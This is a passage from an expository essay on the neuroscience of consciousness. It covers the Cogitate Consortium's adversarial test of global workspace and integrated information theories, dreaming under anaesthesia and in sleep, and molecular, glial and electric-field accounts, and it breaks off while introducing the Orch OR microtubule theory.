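In 2018, supporters of GNWT and IIT met in Seattle with researchers who favoured neither theory to plan a joint experiment, and they named their group the Cogitate Consortium. The theorists helped design the study and stated in advance which results would count against their theories, while neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* seven years later as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (ARC-COGITATE recounts the project's history under the same title).

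The study had 256 participants: 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already inside their skulls. fMRI is good at showing where activity occurs, and MEG is good at showing when. The electrodes show both, but only where doctors have put them.

All the participants did the same easy task. They watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown in one of three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they pressed a button when they saw either of two targets. If the targets were a face and an object, the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, although they were just as visible. In other blocks the roles were reversed. The analysis focused on images that required no response.

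The theories made competing predictions about where the brain represents what a person sees, how long it does so, and which areas synchronise.

| | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees. *True for the category of image, mostly not for its orientation or identity.* | The back of the cortex carries the most information, and the prefrontal cortex adds none. *Confirmed.* |
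| Timing | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when an image appears and again when it disappears. *The first response occurred. The second was almost entirely absent.* | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. *True for category, not for orientation.* |
| Synchrony | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with visual areas. *Not on the planned measure, but yes on an exploratory one.* | Higher and lower visual areas stay synchronised while the image is visible. *Not found.* |

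To test the first prediction, the researchers trained computer programs to tell from brain activity what a participant was looking at. Using implanted-electrode data from the back of the cortex, a program could distinguish faces from objects more than 95% of the time, for about as long as the image was shown. With data from the prefrontal cortex, it was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only for a few tenths of a second. Programs could easily detect which way a face was pointing from activity at the back of the brain, but not from electrode or fMRI data from the front. With MEG data from the front, accuracy was 35%, where chance was 33%, and even that difference may have been due to a signal leaking forward from visual areas.

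This is awkward for GNWT, because participants could clearly see which way the faces pointed. Ferrante and colleagues suggest the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some contents, such as categories. Dehaene thinks the recordings were too coarse to pick up the finer details, which single neurons in monkeys do encode.

GNWT did worse on timing. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. A looser search found one electrode with a pair of responses, but they came earlier than the theory predicted. The method could detect the pattern, since it did so in ten electrodes in visual areas.

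IIT passed its timing test, but on a small number of electrodes. Of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image was visible. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that recorded stronger responses to faces did so, and the others mostly recorded a response when the image first appeared.

IIT failed more clearly on synchrony. Visual areas did synchronise, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at lower frequencies than the theory predicted, and mostly because both areas were responding to the same image. The researchers may have missed something, because they had only 12 electrodes in the lowest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. GNWT also failed on the planned measure. Using a second measure, which they had labelled exploratory, the researchers did find brief links between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces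 and objects.

Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the outcome "effectively a draw". In 1998, Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, had bet David Chalmers that within 25 years neuroscientists would explain how consciousness arises in the brain. He conceded in 2023, when the team presented its first results. A few months later, more than 100 scholars signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

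### Why the experiment could not show necessity

Ferrante and colleagues write that their approach tests whether the proposed mechanisms are "truly necessary for consciousness". The approach can provide evidence against necessity but can't establish it. If a theory says that every change in experience requires a burst of prefrontal activity, then a change without a burst is evidence against the theory, assuming that the person did experience the change and that the electrodes would have detected a burst.

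A successful prediction is much less informative. The researchers did not switch off any region to test whether the images disappeared, so the activity they recorded may have accompanied experience without being needed for it. Every image was also clearly visible, so they could not separate activity that belongs to seeing from activity that an image would have caused even if nobody had seen it. They say they were only testing the two theories where the theories disagree, not trying to find the neural correlates of consciousness.

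Supporters of GNWT and IIT could also revise their claims about where consciousness occurs in the human brain and keep the rest of their theories. The experiment tested those claims, not the claims that consciousness consists in a workspace (GNWT) or integrated information (IIT). *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that some higher-order theories share GNWT's prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so the failure of that prediction counts against them too.

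IIT's supporters say the results show that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex that responded to the images. IIT's supporters also attribute the missing synchrony to a shortage of electrodes and suggest that it may occur at lower frequencies. Both explanations are plausible, but the consortium replies that no earlier study had a better chance of confirming the prediction.

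GNWT's supporters emphasise the brief prefrontal response at the start of each image. It occurred even for irrelevant images and lasted about the same time however long the image was shown. *GNW theoretical framework*, a published reply, describes this as confirming a non-trivial prediction, but objects that the study did not test the theory's central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Dehaene adds that IIT's successful prediction was an easy one, because anyone who knows how visual neurons behave would expect them to keep firing while an image is there, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

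He also says that the second burst was never a core prediction, and that participants may not have noticed the images disappearing. The published plan did say that a burst was expected only if the person consciously detected the disappearance. But a blank screen replacing a face at the centre of gaze is an obvious change. Anil Seth, who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that the missing response was "a significant challenge". I think Seth is right, unless someone can show independently that participants were not aware of the change.

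The consortium's second experiment comes closer to the contrast that GNWT's supporters want. Volunteers play a difficult video game while faces and objects appear in the background, and on a few trials the game stops and asks whether they saw anything. The question comes at least half a second after the image, so the researchers can compare brain responses to seen and unseen images before anyone starts to prepare an answer. According to Dehaene, the early results show differences between the two at about 200 and 350 milliseconds, while the P3b appears only after the question. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, whose individual neurons are easier to record.

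### Recordings inside human brains

*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews 37 papers from 2001 to 2025 based on recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains, like those in the Cogitate study. Most concern vision, and many compare the brain's response to images that a patient reports seeing with its response to identical images that the patient misses. The responses usually begin to differ around 250 milliseconds after the image appears, in visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex and in the prefrontal cortex. But nearly all the patients had to report what they perceived.

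The reviewers' own experiment, with 29 patients, is one of the few exceptions. They trained a program to detect from brain activity whether a patient had seen a faint face and pressed a button. They then tested it on recordings from patients who looked at stronger and weaker faces without responding. The program could distinguish stronger from weaker faces using activity from the underside of the visual cortex, but not from the parietal or frontal cortex. This suggests that the activity in the visual cortex is related to seeing the face and not to reporting it. The reviewers do not treat the negative frontal result as evidence that the frontal cortex is uninvolved, because electrodes that average over large groups of neurons can miss a code carried by only a few of them.

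Other results weaken the case that the visual cortex produces visual experience. In an experiment by Jaan Aru and colleagues, patients found a degraded picture easier to see if they had already been shown a clear version of it. Activity in the higher visual areas increased when the picture was clearer, but not when the patient had already seen the clear version. If those areas produced the experience, their activity should have increased in both cases. Perhaps they only carry out processing that comes before the experience, or perhaps prior exposure made patients readier to say "yes" without changing what they saw.

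Three studies, including Cogitate, found that information about an image lasts at the back of the cortex and fades quickly at the front. The review tentatively concludes that the back mainly holds what people perceive, while the front may send brief signals that help to select it. It remains open whether those signals are part of the experience or come after it. The review also stresses that even the best correlate of experience may not be sufficient for it. To show that posterior areas are sufficient, one would have to show that no activity elsewhere is required.

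They recommend using the same electrodes more often for stimulation. Doctors already pass current through them to plan surgery, and a well-timed pulse could disturb one region just as the patient is looking at something. That would test whether seeing depends on that region.

### Whether experience is continuous

The dispute over Cogitate's timing results depends on a rarely questioned assumption that someone who stares at a face for 1.5 seconds experiences it for all 1.5 seconds. Francis Fallon, a philosopher, and Michael Pitts, who both helped to plan the experiment, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that this assumption has led the field into its present impasse. They think waking experience may be more like ragtime, with uneven rhythms and notes off the beat, than like the continuous stream of conscious contents most people believe it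 to be.

If they are right, activity that lasts as long as the image would no longer support IIT, because the activity might outlast the experience. The missing response at the end of each image would also be less of a problem for GNWT, because participants might not have experienced the ending.

But researchers would then need some other way to establish when experience occurs, because otherwise each side could say that people were conscious exactly when its favoured activity was present. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* offers a possible way, based on the fact that people who are busy with one thing respond more slowly to another. In the experiment as Dehaene describes it, volunteers saw images like those in the Cogitate study and had to make a quick decision about a sound. They took longer to decide if the sound came just as an image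 appeared, even when the image required no response. There was hardly any delay if the sound came as the image disappeared.

This matches the prefrontal activity well and suggests that an image occupies some central resource only briefly. GNWT identifies that resource with consciousness. Victor Lamme, however, thinks that people go on seeing the face after it has stopped competing for their attention. Someone who holds that view can accept the whole result and still say that the experience lasted 1.5 seconds.

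## Patterns of activity that disappear in anaesthesia and dreamless sleep

In dreamless sleep, the cortex keeps its blood supply and its connections, and its neurons go on firing, but experience stops until the person dreams or wakes. So an intact cortex is not enough, and experience may depend on the pattern of activity in its neurons. Researchers have proposed several patterns that might matter: complex responses to a disturbance, signals returning from higher areas to lower ones, activity that spreads across the brain, synchrony, and signalling between the two ends of single neurons.

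All of these patterns change when people lose consciousness, but so do many other things. The useful cases are those where a pattern is present without experience, or missing despite it. The most direct evidence would come from restoring one pattern by itself in an unconscious person and finding that experience returned.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

*Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review, describes how anaesthetics disturb many parts of the brain at once, including the cortex and the systems that control sleep. This makes it hard to tell from a single drug which pattern of activity experience needs, so comparing drugs that work differently is more informative.

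In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) gave 18 healthy volunteers one of three anaesthetics, six people per drug, until they could not be roused. The researchers measured PCI, the complexity of the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse, before and during anaesthesia, and asked the volunteers after they woke what they had experienced.

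| | Propofol | Xenon | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PCI awake | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mean PCI under the drug (range) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) |
| Response to the pulse | Weak and local | Strong and widespread, but uniform | Widespread and varied, as in wakefulness |
| Slow waves per minute | 13 | 24 | 3 |
| People who reported an experience | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

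One volunteer given xenon had the impression of having felt something just before waking, but could not say what. All six people given ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the laboratory.

The volunteers given ketamine were as unresponsive as the others but still had experiences, so a pattern that ketamine abolishes may be needed for responding to the world but not for experience. People may also respond to the world without experiencing anything. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* describes patients who opened their eyes and looked around during episodes similar to sleepwalking. After 19% of the episodes, they reported no experience, though they may have forgotten one.

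Propofol and xenon both lowered PCI, but in different ways. Under propofol, the neurons near the coil responded briefly and the activity did not spread. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a similar local response under midazolam, another sedative that strengthens inhibition. Under xenon, a single large wave spread across the cortex. Sarasso and colleagues think both drugs make cortical neurons fall silent soon after they are activated, which breaks the chain of cause and effect from one area to the next.

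However, everyone who dreamed in this experiment had received ketamine, so the difference in PCI could be an effect of the drug and have little to do with dreaming. Sikka, Hu and Heifets make this objection in *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (2026), a review of 157 studies. They also point out that several later papers reanalysed the same recordings. One of these is Colombo and colleagues' test of the spectral exponent, so its agreement with PCI is not independent confirmation. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) also uses data from 15 of the volunteers.

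Propofol and xenon don't always prevent dreams either. In other experiments, up to 77% of people recalled a dream after propofol and up to 70% after xenon. Sikka and colleagues obtained dream reports from 93% of patients after propofol-based anaesthesia by preparing them beforehand, disturbing them as little as possible as they came round, and interviewing them immediately. Some of these dreams may have happened only as the drug was wearing off.

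### Dreams during low complexity

A fairer test compares people under the same drug who dreamed with those who did not. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, kept 20 volunteers under deep propofol sedation and woke each of them up to three times by calling their name loudly and squeezing a shoulder muscle. The volunteers reported some experience after 24 of the 52 awakenings and no experience after five. They gave no usable answer after the other 23.

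The cortex's response was much less complex under sedation than in wakefulness, but it was no more complex before volunteers reported an experience than before they reported nothing. If their reports were accurate, people can dream without a complex cortical response.

This is the most serious evidence against the claim that experience needs complexity, but it does not refute it. Five reports of no experience are too few for a reliable comparison. Bajwa and colleagues also calculated PCI from about ten minutes of pulses that ended a minute before the awakening, so the dream may have begun after the pulses stopped. But they measured the complexity of the ordinary EEG up to the moment of waking and again found no difference. According to *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, two experiments on natural sleep found no difference in EEG complexity between dream and no-dream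 awakenings either. However, Sikka and colleagues report that Casey and colleagues found lower EEG complexity under propofol when people reported no experience than when they reported a dream, though not under the sedative dexmedetomidine.

### Waking people from the same stage of sleep

Sleep researchers can make a similar comparison without drugs, because people woken from the same stage of sleep sometimes report an experience and sometimes report nothing. In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues recorded sleepers' EEG with 256 electrodes. They woke 32 people a total of 233 times, and another seven people, trained to describe dreams, a total of 815 times.

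In both non-REM and REM sleep, slow activity (1–4 Hz) at the back of the cortex was weaker before people woke and reported an experience than before they woke and reported none. The same difference appeared when people were sure they had experienced something but could not recall what. This makes it less likely that weaker slow activity only helps people remember their dreams, although these people still remembered that they had had an experience.

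Siclari and colleagues then tried to predict whether seven new volunteers were dreaming during non-REM sleep. A computer monitored the back of the cortex and had them woken when slow and fast activity there crossed a set threshold. Of the 62 predictions the researchers could check, 54 (87%) were correct. They tested only moments when the signal was unusually clear, so the method would probably do worse at a random point in the night.

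Other attempts have been less successful. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, assembled recordings of 2,643 awakenings from 505 people. They trained programs to tell sleep with experience from sleep without it, using a subset of these recordings and three electrodes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best program scored 0.586 for non-REM sleep and 0.700 for REM sleep. In *The Dream Catcher experiment*, one team prepared 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep, half with dreams and half without, and a second team that didn't know which were which sorted them no better than chance.

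Three electrodes may miss a change in one part of the cortex that 256 can detect, so these failures don't show that Siclari and colleagues were wrong. But their result is not yet secure. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a 2025 review of awakening studies, says researchers still don't agree on the neural correlates of dreaming.

Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016), in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, applied magnetic pulses to the parietal cortex of six people in non-REM sleep, then woke them. They analysed 187 awakenings, 78 of which produced a report of no experience. In the 30 seconds before those reports, the pulses evoked a larger slow wave than before reports of an experience. Activity at 8–13 Hz also stayed in step with the pulse for less time (159 milliseconds compared with 190). Longer dream reports tended to follow smaller waves, though the correlation was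 weak.

We would expect these differences if neurons fall silent more readily when people have no experience. However, the sample was small, and the difference in duration appeared in only one of the four frequency ranges tested. The researchers found no difference in responses recorded about two minutes before waking, so a ten-minute average like the one Bajwa and colleagues used could easily miss the relevant change. PCI itself is hard to test this way because collecting enough pulses takes several minutes.

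### Feedback from higher to lower areas

Feedback from higher brain areas lets the brain combine incoming signals with context and expectation. In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, this feedback is the basis of experience.

Anaesthetics appear to disrupt feedback from higher brain areas more than the signals travelling up to them. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes how propofol weakens connections in frontal and parietal networks but leaves the networks for basic seeing and hearing relatively unaffected.

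A common way to estimate feedback is to measure how well earlier activity at the front of the brain predicts later activity at the back. Casey and colleagues used this measure when they repeatedly woke people under propofol and dexmedetomidine. The flow from front to back was weaker in people who had been dreaming than in people who had been aware of their surroundings, but it was no weaker in people who reported no experience than in the dreamers. So people can evidently dream without the normal level of this flow, and its loss is a better sign that they have lost awareness of their surroundings than that they have stopped having experiences.

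*Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* reports that the brain's EEG response to a magnetic pulse is weaker in the alpha range (around 8–12 Hz) in people who are dreaming than in people who are awake.

These results do not rule out Lamme's theory, because a measure of flow from front to back does not test loops within the visual cortex. Different measures of feedback also give conflicting results. In another experiment by Casey and colleagues, volunteers heard a series of tones. A model of their brain responses estimated that repeated tones produced stronger feedback in people who had lost contact with their surroundings than in those who had not.

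### Ignition

According to global neuronal workspace theory, a content becomes conscious only if it triggers ignition, a sudden, brain-wide increase in activity. In the proposed mechanism, neurons with long-range connections excite one another until the activity sustains itself. Studies of anaesthesia and sleep add to the evidence from experiments on seen and unseen images.

Propofol has the effect the theory would predict. Under the drug, local groups of neurons in the human brain keep firing, but only during certain phases of a slow wave, and the timing differs between areas. Bursts of activity that normally pass from one group of neurons to another also become smaller and shorter.

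Results under xenon anaesthesia show that widespread cortical activity alone is not enough for experience. A magnetic pulse activated more of the cortex under xenon than under ketamine, but nobody given xenon described an experience. Supporters of global workspace theory can reply that ignition must broadcast a particular content, whereas under xenon the whole cortex produced much the same wave.

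People can dream in non-REM sleep while slow waves continue at the front of the brain, which seems to count against a theory that makes prefrontal cortex a main hub. However, Siclari and colleagues also found more fast activity in parts of the frontal cortex before people reported an experience than before they reported none. There was no such increase when people knew they had experienced something but could not recall it, so the frontal activity may have helped people remember the dream. Another possibility is that a dream needs some broadcasting, which the EEG was too coarse to detect in every case.

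### Synchrony and seizures

Neurons are synchronous when they are active in step. Signals that reach a neuron at the same moment are more likely to make it fire, so synchrony could help distant brain areas influence one another. In two macaques trained to hold down a button, a rhythm shared by a touch area and a movement-planning area broke down under propofol before the animals stopped responding, which is some evidence for this. But the button showed only whether the monkeys could respond, not whether they were conscious. Even in fully awake people, the Cogitate experiment did not find the lasting synchrony between visual areas that integrated information theory predicts.

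Some kinds of synchrony increase when consciousness is lost. In mice, general anaesthesia makes layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which are cells in the deep cortex, fire in step across large distances. In monkeys, the anaesthetic propofol makes cortical areas more synchronous at about one cycle per second but less synchronous above four.

Generalised seizures, which involve both hemispheres, are the most dramatic example. In a typical absence seizure, large electrical waves recur about three times a second while the person stares blankly. In a tonic-clonic seizure, neurons across much of the brain fire together far more intensely, and the person collapses, stiffens and jerks.

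Intense, synchronous activity is not enough for experience, since hardly anyone thinks that people remain conscious throughout a tonic-clonic seizure. One likely reason is that neurons all doing the same thing cannot produce varied patterns, and the response to a pulse under xenon is similarly uniform. But the synchrony itself may not end consciousness, because seizures also disrupt the thalamus and brainstem. People may also be conscious during some seizures and forget it afterwards, and some can still answer simple questions during an absence seizure. Experience might still need more selective synchrony, between particular areas at particular frequencies.

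### The two ends of a pyramidal neuron

Another proposal concerns processes inside single cells. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons have their cell body deep in the cortex and a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches almost to the surface. Shorter branches near the cell body receive much of the input from the senses, while the far end of the apical dendrite receives much of the feedback from higher areas. When the two ends are coupled, a signal arriving at the far end can make the cell fire. When they are uncoupled, feedback may still reach the cell but have little effect on its output.

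ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes how Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum of Humboldt University of Berlin tested this coupling in mice in 2020. When they used light to activate the far ends of the apical dendrites, the cell bodies fired strongly in awake mice but not under any of three anaesthetics. Coupling also failed in awake mice when the researchers inactivated a part of the thalamus that communicates with higher areas of the cortex, or blocked the cortex's receptors for certain chemical signals, including acetylcholine.

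These experiments suggest how different drugs could disrupt feedback without silencing the cortex. They also link the proposal to the thalamus, where electrical stimulation can wake anaesthetised monkeys. The experiments show that coupling fails under anaesthesia, but because mice can't report whether they were dreaming, they don't show that it fails whenever experience stops.

Ketamine is a problem for the proposal. According to *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026), ketamine is among the drugs that make the far ends of these dendrites less excitable, which uncouples them from the cell body. But people often have vivid dreams under ketamine. If their neurons are also uncoupled during these dreams, dreaming does not require coupling.

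Nobody has shown that they are. The mice may have received a stronger dose, and ketamine's effects on the cortex change with dose. Sarasso and colleagues also point out that ketamine raises acetylcholine in the cortex, whereas propofol does not. Since coupling depends partly on acetylcholine, some coupling might survive in a dreaming person. A good test would measure coupling in human neurons, or find a marker of it in human recordings, and compare dreamers with people who report no experience under the same drug.

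### Restoring one pattern at a time

Nobody has shown that restoring any of these patterns alone brings experience back, so all of them remain correlates. Complexity tracks experience best. It is high in wakefulness and under ketamine and usually low when people report no experience, but dreams under propofol make it doubtful that experience requires it. Front-to-back flow looks unnecessary for dreaming. Nobody has tested feedback within sensory areas, ignition or dendritic coupling as directly in people who might be dreaming.

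The study in which monkeys woke during thalamic stimulation comes closest to a restoration experiment. But deep-layer activity and synchrony recovered together, so the study can't show which of them mattered. The stimulation might also have recoupled the pyramidal neurons, but the researchers did not measure that.

More recent work identifies cells that researchers could control individually. *Convergent Control of NREM Sleep and Anesthesia* (2025) reports that one type of layer 5 neuron in the prefrontal cortex of mice becomes more active under anaesthesia, while most other cortical neurons become less active. The study also links these neurons to non-REM sleep. Researchers do not yet know whether anaesthetics with different chemical targets all activate them.

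*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) compares several mammals and combines brain data with computer models. Its results suggest that anaesthetics reduce the integration of information across the brain partly by changing how inhibitory cells control the output of other neurons. The paper proposes using light to control these cells in animals, with and without anaesthesia, and measuring whether integration changes.

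That experiment could show whether one kind of cell is enough to restore a brain-wide pattern. To find out whether experience also returns, researchers would need a similarly selective method that is safe in people, who could say afterwards whether they had felt anything.

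## Glia, chemical signals, electric fields and molecules inside neurons

General anaesthetics are small molecules that attach to proteins in and around neurons, so molecular events can end consciousness. The anaesthetics may do this only by disturbing patterns of spikes and the signals that spikes send across synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical onto another. Alternatively, some finer-scale process may matter in its own right. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list glial cells, hormones, gap junctions and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things a faithful emulation might have to include, and say the importance of each is still uncertain.

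A fine detail could matter in three ways. It could change behaviour, so that a model without it would behave incorrectly. It could act only through its effect on spikes, in which case any simpler rule that produced the same spikes could replace it. Or it could affect experience directly, so that two brains with identical spikes might have different experiences.

| Process | Typical speed | Reach | Simpler stand-in for a model |
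|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators | Fractions of a second to minutes | Many cells around each release site | A slowly changing level of excitability for each type of neuron |
| Neuropeptides | Seconds to hours | Further, by diffusion | The same, plus a map of which cells have the receptors |
| Astrocyte signals | Seconds | Synapses near the cell, sometimes neighbouring astrocytes | Slow changes in the strength of synapses |
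| Gap junctions | Under a millisecond | Cells that touch | An electrical resistance between two neurons |
| Electric fields | Almost instant | Mostly a fraction of a millimetre | A small added voltage, calculated from nearby currents |
| Ion channels and receptors | Under a millisecond to seconds | One patch of a cell's membrane | The average share of channels that are open |

### Chemicals that spread between cells

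Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, acetylcholine and histamine can spread beyond the synapse and affect many neurons at once. In slices of prefrontal cortex, activating one kind of acetylcholine receptor makes some neurons keep firing long after their input ends. Propofol suppresses this sustained firing, according to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*.

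People can have experiences with very little of some neuromodulators. The neurons that release noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine almost stop firing in REM sleep, yet people still dream. Acetylcholine is plentiful in REM sleep, but people can keep talking while their EEG is slowed by atropine, which blocks many acetylcholine receptors. Losing several neuromodulators at once may have worse effects. When Case Vanderwolf blocked both acetylcholine and serotonin in rats, their EEG stayed slow even when they walked, and they behaved much like rats without a cortex.

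Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, usually act more slowly. People with type 1 narcolepsy have lost most of the neurons that make one of them, orexin. They fall asleep suddenly and sometimes start dreaming before they are fully asleep, so orexin seems to keep the brain steadily in one state. They are still conscious, though, which means people can evidently have experiences with very little orexin.

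Some of these chemicals matter more for one anaesthetic than for another. The tuberomammillary nucleus, a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, supplies the brain with histamine. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* reports that damage to this nucleus increases sensitivity to isoflurane but not to propofol, pentobarbital or ketamine.

A model could probably leave out the molecules, but it would have to reproduce their effects. When researchers activated single neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, the signals often didn't follow the worm's wiring diagram, partly because some of its neurons communicate through neuropeptides released outside synapses. A model based on the wiring alone would often have predicted the wrong responses.

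### Glia

The human brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, but glial cells do not communicate by spikes. Star-shaped glial cells called astrocytes supply neurons with fuel, clear away used neurotransmitter and respond to nearby activity with rises in calcium that last for seconds. Several anaesthetics suppress these calcium signals even when neurons still respond when an animal's whiskers are touched.

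Activating astrocytes can also change an animal's level of arousal. Activating those in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem arousal centre, promotes wakefulness and speeds recovery from isoflurane anaesthesia. Activating those in one part of the thalamus speeds recovery from another anaesthetic, sevoflurane, mainly through neurons that project to the prefrontal cortex. In the thalamus, at least, astrocytes seem to act by changing neurons' activity.

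*Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells, took longer to become anaesthetised and woke sooner. The activity of their neurons also changed in different ways in different brain regions. These mice were awake before the anaesthetic, so mice can be awake without microglia, at least for a while. Astrocytes are harder to rule out because neurons soon malfunction without them. Astrocytes are therefore at least an enabling condition, but it is unclear whether they are anything more.

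### Gap junctions and electric fields

Gap junctions are tiny channels that let current flow directly between neighbouring cells. In the adult cortex they mostly link inhibitory neurons of the same type and help them fire in synchrony. Mice without the main protein in these junctions have weaker fast brain rhythms and some trouble with memory and seeing in dim light, but they still sleep, wake and explore.

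Neurons can also influence their neighbours without contact. The currents flowing in and out of cells create an electric field in the surrounding fluid, which slightly changes the voltage of other cells, an effect called ephaptic coupling. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied fields about as strong as the brain's own to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the neurons' voltage by less than a millivolt, far too little to make a resting cell fire, but they shifted the timing of spikes in cells that were already active. In 2019, Dominique Durand's group found that slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, could cross a complete cut if the two pieces lay close together.

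Nobody knows what a brain without ephaptic coupling would be like, because nobody can remove the electric field without also changing the currents that create it.

Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey, proposes that the brain's electromagnetic field is what is conscious. Each neuron carries only a little of the information in a scene, and it is hard to see what brings the pieces together. The field could do this because it combines the contributions of many neurons at every point in space. McFadden thinks the field also affects behaviour by triggering neurons that are already close to firing. A computer could calculate this influence and reproduce the neurons' spikes, but its chips would produce quite different fields, so on McFadden's view it would not have the experience.

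In the 1950s, Karl Lashley and Roger Sperry tested an older field theory by putting pieces of metal into the visual cortex of monkeys and cats to short-circuit the electric currents there. The animals could still tell shapes apart, which is evidence against any theory in which vision depends on the large-scale shape of the field. But nobody measured how much the metal disturbed more local fields.

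People also stay conscious in MRI scanners, whose magnetic fields are enormously stronger than the brain's. McFadden replies that a steady magnetic field hardly affects the electrical patterns his theory is about, which seems fair. Weak currents passed through the scalp are a more direct test, because they produce electric fields in the cortex nearly as strong as natural ones. Most people notice only a tingling of the skin.

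### What anaesthetics act on

Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve well in oil work at lower doses. They concluded that anaesthetics dissolve in the fatty membranes of neurons. *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anaesthetics affect plants, recounts that Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same relationship in 1984 for a firefly protein, with no membrane present. Anaesthetics evidently slip into greasy pockets in many proteins, so a close match between a drug's potency and its effect on one protein does not show that the drug causes anaesthesia by acting on that protein.

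Much of the effect of anaesthetics comes from their action on two kinds of receptor. The GABA-A receptor is a channel that lets chloride into a neuron and makes it less likely to fire. Propofol, etomidate and inhaled anaesthetics such as isoflurane keep it open for longer. Ketamine and xenon mainly block NMDA receptors, which excite neurons. But volunteers reported vivid dreams under ketamine and none under xenon, so knowing which receptor a drug blocks is not enough to predict the experience.

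Researchers can test a target by altering it genetically, and they have found several that contribute:

- A change to one amino acid makes certain GABA-A receptors insensitive to many anaesthetics. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, showed that isoflurane still affects the altered receptor, though less strongly.
- HCN1 channels help to set how excitable a neuron is. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* cites experiments in which mice without them needed a 47% higher dose of propofol to lose consciousness.
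- Isoflurane opens a calcium channel inside cells, the type 1 ryanodine receptor. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, mice with a version that isoflurane cannot open were more resistant to the drug, although they slept normally.
- Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, depend on a group of proteins called complex I. Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, note that worms and children with defects in it can be unusually sensitive to inhaled anaesthetics. Isoflurane itself inhibits complex I, which leaves synapses short of energy.

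None of these changes makes an animal immune to anaesthesia in general, so anaesthetics probably act on several targets at once. A single drug can also produce different effects through different targets. In mice that lacked one component of some GABA-A receptors, etomidate no longer impaired memory but was as sedating as before.

A model can reproduce some effects of molecules without simulating the molecules themselves. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* represents drugs like propofol by lengthening inhibitory signals, and drugs like ketamine by shortening excitatory ones. Either change can switch the simulated brain into the slow waves of deep anaesthesia.

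Experiments on ketamine suggest that a change in neural activity can also be enough to alter experience. In rodents, ketamine sets off a rhythm of one to three cycles per second in deep cells of the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, but only if the cells have working HCN1 channels. When researchers used light to impose the same rhythm, the animals behaved as though they had received the drug. A patient with epilepsy had a similar rhythm in the corresponding area while feeling dissociated, or detached from reality, and brief electrical stimulation there brought on the same feeling. The drug's action on molecules seems to matter here because of the neural activity it causes, since light or an electric current can substitute for it.

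### Quantum processes in microtubules

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose place the source of experience inside the neuron. Cells contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that serve as scaffolding and as tracks for transport. They consist of a protein called tubulin. In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a tubulin molecule can be in two shapes at once, which physicists call a superposition, and a great many tubulins can share one such quantum state. Penrose thinks that gravity makes the state unstable, so that it collapses by itself after a time

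t = ħ / E_G,

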